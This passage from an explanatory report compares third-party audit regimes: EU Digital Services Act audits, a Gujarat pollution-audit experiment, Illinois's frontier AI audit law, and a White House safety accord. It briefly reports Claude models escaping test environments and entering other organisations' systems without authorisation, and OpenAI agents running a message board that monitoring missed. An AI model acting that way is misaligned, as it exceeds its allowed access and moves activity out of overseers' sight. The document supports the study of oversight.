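| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
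| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, since platforms had a year to fix what the first auditors criticised. But the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A negative opinion can therefore disappear because the next auditor reaches no conclusion on that duty, as happened to X on three duties. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

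Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 and the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so a single fault may count several times.

In 2025, platforms most often failed in their fairly simple duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of audit opinions were negative, compared with only 5% on the main duty to assess systemic risks. Platforms may be better at assessing risks than at notifying people, but auditors can also show that a message was late much more easily than that a platform overlooked a danger to elections.

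### Why auditors declined to conclude

In 2025, auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk assessment and mitigation duties for about one service in six, usually because the Commission was already investigating the platform. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY had skipped 14 duties at Facebook in the first round, while KPMG had skipped six at TikTok. In the second round, Zalando's auditors also reached no conclusion on many duties, but their reason was a lack of evidence.

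The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte, advised that in many cases auditors should not judge whether a platform complied with a duty while the Commission is investigating it. The group argued that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

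The argument about evidence is weak, because somebody else may always know more than the auditor, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip duties under investigation. The fear of contradiction is easier to understand, but it leaves out of the audit the duties where the Commission most doubts compliance. FTI Consulting gave opinions on duties under investigation when it audited X in 2024, so doing so was at least possible.

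### How far the audits examined algorithms

Even a positive audit opinion may reveal little about the AI that runs a platform. In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. EY inspected documents and code, for example to check that the main factors in YouTube's recommender system matched the public description, but it did not appear to make its own assessment of the risks the system creates. In the dieting example, an auditor who worked this way could confirm that the platform had followed its own method for scoring the risk to teenagers, yet not find out how many such videos a teenager sees.

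The DSA gives auditors the right to access relevant data, and the detailed audit rules require tests if an auditor has reasonable doubts. Holznagel thinks that research, press reports and whistleblowers had already given auditors plenty of reason for doubt about recommender systems.

Simple tests from a user's account might also have found more problems. Large platforms must offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option on after users chose it, but EY did not mention the problem. KPMG reports that negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared in 2025. That could mean that platforms now describe their systems better without having made them safer.

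### X, its auditors and the Commission

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for breaching three duties. Two auditors had already examined X, and the table compares their opinions with the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). The first column of opinions comes from FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) and the second from BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

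| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, September 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Keeping a searchable public archive of advertisements | Positive on one part, positive with comments on two | No conclusion | Breach |
| Giving researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |
| Considering how recommender and other systems affect risks | Negative | No conclusion | No decision yet |
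| Mitigating systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion | No decision yet |

FTI and the Commission agreed that X had breached the duty on design, but for different reasons. FTI objected that X had no established procedure for finding "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users). The Commission objected to a particular design, the blue checkmark, because X gave "verified" status to accounts it had not really verified.

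FTI and the Commission saw some of the same faults in X's advertising archive but judged them differently. FTI found the search results too difficult for an average user, and it got an error message when it tried to reach the archive through the programming interface that the DSA requires. It still concluded that X complied. The Commission cited both observations against X and wrote that the failed test alone pointed to a breach. This seems right, since a platform can hardly comply with a duty to provide an interface if an auditor can't get it to work.

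The Commission also ran more extensive tests and found that X's search tool made users wait 200 seconds for a report that the Commission could obtain in 15 seconds. A French researcher had meanwhile collected advertisements shown to 151 X users and searched for them in the archive, but found only 52% of one sample and 58% of another.

FTI and the Commission disagreed completely on access for researchers. FTI gave a positive opinion, while the Commission found that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, gave researchers too little data and forbade them to collect public posts automatically. The Commission had sent X its preliminary findings on all three duties in July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished, so FTI did not simply adopt the regulator's view.

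X argued that the favourable audit of its advertising archive showed compliance. The Commission replied that audits inform its work but that it need not accept their conclusions "at face-value". The auditor's record of a failed test was more useful to the regulator here than the opinion based on it. The case covers only one platform and three duties, which is too few to show how often auditors are too lenient.

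### A new auditor

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties under investigation, including all those in the table.

Albert considers X's change of auditor a sign that a platform can drop an inconvenient one. X may have had other reasons, and some EU audit laws even require companies to change auditors periodically. But of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. FTI, however, remained Pornhub's auditor after rating it non-compliant on protecting minors, and gave it the same rating the following year, in 2026.

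BDO gave X no negative opinion on any single duty, but called its overall opinion "negative" because it could not assess those ten. It wrote that the result would have been positive with comments without them. In a similar situation at Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion. A reader who compares only the overall opinions would think that BDO had found a breach at X.

After the fine, X agreed to improve the archive and researchers' access. The European Commission requires an independent audit of these changes, and X must fully implement any recommendations, whereas it could refuse those from the ordinary yearly audits.

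### What publication added and redaction removed

The audit reports contain details that platforms had not made easy to find. Holznagel learned from Facebook's audit that it considers a decision on a user's complaint timely if it comes within 72 hours. Facebook also treats users as "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them in the country concerned for 24 hours. Critics can now argue that this threshold is too lenient, where before they would have had to guess it.

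Publication also lets readers follow both sides of a dispute. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the newest round of reports, which was still incomplete on 1 December. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument. Scott and Jahangir also built a searchable library of the reports for use with AI assistants, which helps because many reports run to hundreds of pages.

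The documents are less informative about whether users are safe. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated the problem mostly as one of images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images.

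X has also made a version of BSA's argument about candour, warning that platforms will write less in their risk assessments if the Commission uses those assessments as evidence. Platforms do have that incentive, but the Commission held that none of X's arguments changed its finding on the checkmark.

Readers often can't tell how auditors reached their opinions. Zornetta (*Beyond Self-Reporting*, 2026) studied all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. KPMG found that auditors were still inconsistent in 2025 about disclosing how they had tested compliance with each duty.

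Platforms may remove confidential information from the public versions of their audit reports, as well as details that could weaken security or harm users. Regulators receive the complete text with the reasons for each removal. The public version of FTI's audit of X omits the names of FTI's staff. FTI also declined to attach proof of their expertise because anyone might read it, but offered to share it confidentially on request. These omissions make it harder to judge the auditor but leave most of the findings intact. Secrecy during the audit limited it more than these omissions did. FTI wrote that it could collect less evidence in some areas because X considered information commercially or legally privileged, so even an unredacted report would lack that evidence. Nobody seems to have counted how much platforms redact overall.

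### Complaints about vague duties and cost

Auditors and platforms complain that the DSA does not define its broadest duties. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk partly to "broad and subjective interpretation" and sees a need for more guidance. X argued that the Commission should have issued guidelines before punishing it. The Commission answered that the law allows it to issue guidelines but does not require it to, and that waiting for them would leave users unprotected.

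The Commission's answer is convincing for the advertising archive, because the law lists what the archive must contain. X's complaint is stronger for the duty to mitigate risks, because two competent auditors could disagree about which measures are "reasonable". But auditors have handled this vagueness in a way that favours their clients. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, left the interpretation of ambiguous terms to Meta, and BDO gave X the same responsibility. Holznagel objects that auditors then measure compliance with the platform's reading of the law. An auditor could instead publish its own reading and let the platform, the Commission or a court dispute it.

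Guidance seems to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their procedures with them. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a KPMG article in Compact, predicts that the guidelines will influence the 2026 audits although they aren't binding. Those audits also cover new rules on researchers' access to data and, for companies that signed it, a code of conduct on disinformation.

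Each addition gives auditors more to examine and probably raises the price. Data on what platforms pay does not seem to be public, so complaints about cost are hard to judge, but FTI's audit of X took ten people more than five months. Google can easily afford an audit on that scale, but Wikipedia, run by a non-profit that relies largely on donations, must also be audited every year.

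## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

Platforms normally choose and pay their own auditors under the DSA, as do most other companies that commission AI audits. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient. It is hard to tell from AI audits how much this matters, because a company that replaces a critical auditor, as X did, may have other reasons for doing so.

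The best measurement of how the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. The four economists changed how some factories got their auditors, then had independent teams measure the pollution again to see which auditors had reported it truthfully.

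### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons and sample the air emissions and waste water. They send their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The audit rules included several safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

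Audit prices were also suspiciously low. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Most plants in the study were textile factories, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

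| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| How much? | About 24,000 rupees on average, by negotiation | A fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | Only for research, near the end of the study | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
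| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, which the study calls backchecks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Auditors in the new system knew that backchecks were possible. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

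### False reports and emissions

In the old system, 44% of the backcheck readings were above the legal limit, but auditors reported only about 16% of the same readings as violations. Auditors therefore falsely reported compliance for 29% of all readings, a difference calculated before rounding.

Auditors tended to report figures just inside the limit. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. If plants had been keeping their emissions just low enough to pass, the backchecks would have shown the same pattern.

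The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

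The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many remained above the limit. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

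Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

### Cause and effect

The experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, so the two groups were similar in other respects. For example, roughly 70% of the plants in each group submitted an audit. A large difference in false reporting is therefore very likely an effect of the new system.

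The new system might still have attracted better auditors because it paid more. But in the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the new one. These firms evidently knew how to audit honestly and did so more often when the incentives changed. A stricter comparison, which also uses the backchecks, found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

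The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed to the 80% reduction, because the plants in the new system got all the changes together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The reduction could be due mostly to plants no longer choosing their auditors, to the backchecks, or to a fee high enough to cover the cost of an audit.

Writers on AI sometimes overlook that the trial did not test paying auditors from a common pool on its own. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party AI audits, summarises the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when the money came from a common pool instead of the audited firm. That is true, but a legislature that created only the pool could not assume it would get the same result.

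There is some evidence on the effects of the individual changes. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at plants in the old system. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the changes separately.

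Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, higher fees and backchecks reinforce one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. Backchecks alone would leave them with a reason to please the plant that might rehire them. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the laboratory tests.

### Can anyone backcheck an AI audit?

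Unlike most AI auditors, pollution auditors can measure the pollutant with an instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particles. An AI audit may lack such an instrument, a legal limit, or both.

The triage vendor's claim of 95% is fairly easy to check. A second auditor could take a random sample of the 4,000 records, run the same version of the model and see whether the first auditor counted correctly. Both would need to use the same doctors' judgements about which patients were urgent.

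New York's impact ratios are also easy to recalculate from the same data, though the city sets no minimum ratio. By contrast, no instrument can measure whether a video platform took "reasonable" measures to protect teenagers. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second auditor on such a question, they might mostly learn to guess what the second auditor would say.

Tests of frontier models fall in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that small differences in the setup, the model version or even the timing of requests can change the results substantially. Developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, and a provider may substitute a weaker version when its servers are busy. A discrepancy between two auditors' results may therefore have an innocent explanation.

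Pollution also varies from day to day, but in Gujarat the researchers had more than 1,100 pairs of readings, and both sides used the same standard procedures. Random errors largely cancel out across that many pairs. If two AI evaluators use different prompts, their results could still differ no matter how many questions they ask. A useful backcheck would require the first auditor to record the prompts, settings and model version, and the developer to keep that version available.

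The engineering colleges had to send people to factories. Checking may be easier with AI in this respect, because an evaluator can test a public model through an ordinary customer account without the developer's knowledge. An evaluator could not check unreleased models or a company's internal records this way.

The size of the effect is even less likely to transfer. Auditors under the DSA gave most platforms a negative overall opinion, so they were not nearly as willing to please the companies they audited as Gujarat's auditors were. An honest audit also changes little unless someone acts on it. The most polluting plants cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, whereas New York's audit law doesn't require employers to act on a bad impact ratio.

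### Who else could pay?

Philanthropists and AI companies currently provide most of the money for outside assessments of frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that competition for companies' contracts could reduce audits to "rubber stamping". It lists several other funding sources but says little about their drawbacks.

| Who pays | Main attraction | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about losses they insure |
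| A pool run by a regulator | The company cannot reward a lenient auditor with its fee | Delay, and dependence on the regulator's competence |
| Business customers in high-risk fields | They want to know whether the product works | Each may wait for another to pay, and they may lack access |
| A levy on the industry | A small charge could pay for many audits | Companies may regain influence if their own association distributes the money |
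| A mixture | One payer's weakness matters less | More complicated, with less clarity about who is responsible |

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers insurers and regulators most promising, because an accurate report is more useful to them than a satisfied client. But it notes that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and it expects insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might pay to find out how often the triage model misses urgent patients, but have little reason to investigate a catastrophe it doesn't cover.

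The regulator's pool is closest to the Gujarat system, especially if the regulator also assigns the auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects auditors appointed by a public body to have fewer conflicts of interest. But the extra bureaucracy may delay audits and limit their number. Private auditors may also get less access than a public authority would, and they can still have a conflict of interest if they sell the company other services.

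Random assignment would be awkward for frontier developers. The few qualified auditors have different specialities, so one who knows biology may know little about cyberattacks. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients. A regulator could, for example, choose a qualified team at random and keep it for three years, though by then the team might have grown too friendly with the company.

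A developer can still influence an auditor it doesn't pay. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment, but a non-profit that wants to test the next model still needs the developer's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this pressure on evaluators in general. One remedy, described in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), is to give early access to a group of auditors whom the developer did not select. This would stop the developer from choosing its auditors, even without agreement on a new way to pay them.

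The EU has moved in this direction for some AI systems by letting the Commission assign the notified body, though the provider still pays. If companies continue to pay, the fee can at least not depend on the result. Auditors can also limit the share of their fees that comes from any one client. In other fields, the threshold for concern is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but an audit firm that specialises in frontier AI has so few possible clients that it would struggle to stay below that.

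*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends no particular model, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment, but in January it called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the auditee-pays model can reply that auditors have a reputation to protect. If readers stop believing an auditor's reports, clients have less reason to buy them.

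*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence for this from the same market. It compared 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system. A few reported accurately and still found clients. Auditors at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, and their clients were 22% less likely to suffer a costly penalty. The researchers think that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. This is the opposite of the adverse selection among TRUSTe's privacy seals.

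But with only 17 firms, the difference in pay could easily be due to chance. More importantly, 15 of the 17 appeared to report less pollution than the backchecks found. Reputation supported only a small honest part of the market. Even that probably required a regulator that could tell good auditors from bad ones, which the head of Gujarat's regulator said it could do. A hospital reading its first AI audit report has no experience in telling them apart.

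An auditor can also profit from a reputation for leniency if clients know about it and the readers of its reports don't. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may work better when a few large firms dominate the market, because such firms have more to lose. But they add that American experience shows even a very concentrated market doesn't keep reports reliable without oversight. A few large firms also dominate DSA audits.

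The other reply is that auditors will be careful if they have to pay for the harm their mistakes cause. This is plausible, but the Gujarat study did not test liability. The nearest equivalent in the old system was the threat of losing certification, which did not prevent widespread false reporting. Courts can also be slow. A French court found the certifier of the PIP breast implants negligent only 11 years after the authorities discovered the fraud.

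*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that too much liability could lead competent auditors to refuse the most dangerous cases, because their fee may be tiny compared with the damage a frontier model could do. A company might also sue over an honest but unfavourable report that lowered its share price, which would give auditors another reason to be lenient. The paper therefore proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that somebody remains liable if the system causes harm.

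An auditor loses no reputation and faces no liability for a false report that nobody discovers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Companies could still choose their auditors under this proposal, so it would keep one of the incentives that the Gujarat experiment removed.

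## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and yearly audits begin in 2028. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so the law keeps the main incentive problem of the Gujarat factories.

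California and New York require developers to publish safety documents. Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

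### Which companies and which risks

The audit duty applies to a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among these companies. A developer that first meets the definition after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the duty applies.

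The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A hospital whose triage software runs on a frontier model would therefore learn nothing from the audit about emergencies the software misses.

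From January 2028 each of these developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, release decisions, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The audit duty starts on the same day as the framework duty, so the first auditors will have little history under the Illinois framework to examine, though most of the developers will already have a framework for California. The act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no date for the first report.

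### What Illinois asks of the auditor

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such specialists before could qualify. No public body has to approve the auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed those standards for other subjects. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are nascent.

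To protect the auditor's independence, the act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. It does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor. It is also unclear whether a firm that advised the developer on its framework may then audit compliance with it, since a past consulting contract may not count as a financial interest. New York City's hiring law is stricter on this point because it bars anyone who helped develop a tool from auditing it.

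The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the act. In return, it may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises, forbidding copying and restricting note-taking. Some of this is sensible, because developers have secrets that foreign governments would like to steal. But an auditor with few notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding, and a second auditor could hardly repeat the work.

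The auditor's signed report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor examined;
- the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest.

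Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that could harm security, and must say in general terms what it removed and why. Officials who ask for access to the report are also entitled only to a redacted version, whereas regulators under the EU's Digital Services Act get the complete text. The attorney general, the only one who can sue under the Illinois act, may therefore have to start from a report that the developer has edited.

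### Checking a developer against its own promises

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the act, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks. The wording of the act supports DLA Piper's reading. The auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether the developer met the requirements in other sections, such as reporting safety incidents to the state on time and protecting whistleblowers.

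In the part of an audit that covers the developer's framework, the developer has written most of the criteria. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that the head of safety will approve each release in writing. An auditor can ask for the test records and the approval, compare their dates with the release date, and interview the head of safety. If she signed two days after the release, the auditor has found a deviation. The auditor would have found none if the developer had promised only "appropriate" tests and "suitable" approval.

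The act gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the act and faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Readers may criticise a vague framework, but the act gives private individuals no right to sue over it.

Two events from 2026 show the limits of this kind of audit. In the first, OpenAI failed to notice its agents' message board. An auditor could have reported this gap if OpenAI had committed in its framework to monitoring all internal use, but OpenAI would have been in compliance if it had committed to monitoring only the riskiest work. In the second, Anthropic made a judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons. The auditor would not have to decide whether that judgement was right, as with an ISO 42001 certificate.

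Still, the auditor can check more than the developer's compliance with its framework. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor with the original test results could compare them with the published summary and see whether the developer had left out the worst ones. California also forbids false statements but doesn't require an outside audit to check for them. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could also find that the person responsible for safety has no power to delay a release, even if the framework never promised such power.

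A developer with two documents could put its stricter promises in the one that Illinois doesn't audit. OpenAI has two frameworks, for example, and an Illinois auditor would mainly test the one written for OpenAI's legal duties. A false claim about the other might still violate the rule against misleading statements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord followed several incidents in which models accessed systems they should not have. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations'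 systems without authorisation.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems.
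2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with the issues.

This structure is sensible and resembles how large companies already supervise their accounts. It goes further than Illinois in one respect, because the auditor checks whether the controls work, not only whether the company kept its promises. But "as intended" presumably means as the company intended, so a weak control could pass if it works as designed.

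The accord creates no legal duty. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their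 work.

The order of these steps is odd because the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors could use as criteria, and the board committee will probably meet before any auditor has much to report. The auditor's job has also become less clear. The accord calls for the auditor to assess controls, but the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the auditor will "monitor model safety". Monitoring a model all year is a much larger task than checking the company's controls once.

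### Who qualifies as an auditor?

Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, welcomed the accord but pointed out that it doesn't specify who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and neither customers nor regulators could easily tell the difference. Desai wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and outside review of the assessors' work.

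Schellman sells AI assessments and already certifies Anthropic's management system, so it would probably benefit from these rules. Accreditation in particular favours established audit firms over small research groups that may know more about models. The criticism is still right, because under the accord a company could hire either a group that spends six months trying to make its model misbehave or a consultancy that spends a week reading its policies.

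The accord's four layers also don't mention publication. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the audit is a tool for internal improvement, and the public can verify it only if the company chooses to show it. This suits BSA's old argument for confidential assessments better than it suits the companies' stated purpose of building public confidence, since an audit that nobody outside the company can read will do little for that confidence. At the signing, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

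The companies now mostly argue about the terms of outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI are both subject to the Illinois law, and each also accepted an external auditor in the accord. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters exclusive of 13 October whose headline describes a fight over "what gets made public" behind the industry's call for independent reviews.

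A federal law could settle the question of publication. Illinois lets developers follow a federal rule on safety incidents instead of its own act if that rule requires independent audits at least roughly as strict. The voluntary accord would be very unlikely to qualify. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, might qualify, since its full name includes the words "independent evaluation", but only if Congress passes it with strong enough audit rules.

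### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers a way to compare such schemes. The table gives the main features of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Limited | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Time | Typically a few weeks | Months | Continuous, over several years | Continuous |
| Access | Often just the model's programming interface and company documents | More non-public records, including safety cases | Everything, including model internals and staff | Also hardware, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
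| Reliance on the company's word | Heavy | Limited, with conclusions based mainly on direct evidence | Slight | Almost none |
| Scope | One system | Systems and the practices around them, by sample | In principle all the company's activities | The same, including any it tries to hide |
| What it can miss | Gaps between documents and practice | Problems outside the sample, and skilled fraud | Very sophisticated deception | Entirely new ways to cheat |
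| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

A developer might say that its staff never use a new model until it has passed a safety test. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, asks staff about it and tries the model, and can then report that nothing looked badly wrong. At AAL-2, the auditor picks several models and checks the log entries to confirm that each was tested before its first internal use. The auditor also repeats some of the tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one the company runs.

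The AAL-2 auditor would still miss a model that appears in no record. An AAL-3 auditor could find it through compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power. A large undisclosed training run would leave an unexplained gap. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may falsify those records too, and would rely on chips that can prove what software they ran and on several teams working independently of one another.

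Much of this doesn't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present. Compute accounting is technically hard, and the highest level needs formally verified cryptographic tools, and hardware that inspectors can test for tampering. AAL-3 also faces institutional obstacles because it requires several accredited auditors, a body that oversees them, and funding from someone other than the developer. In January the paper guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

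The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-4 mainly as preparation for extreme cases, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which test, certify or insure AI and would probably gain work if audits became normal. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

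### Illinois and the accord on this scale

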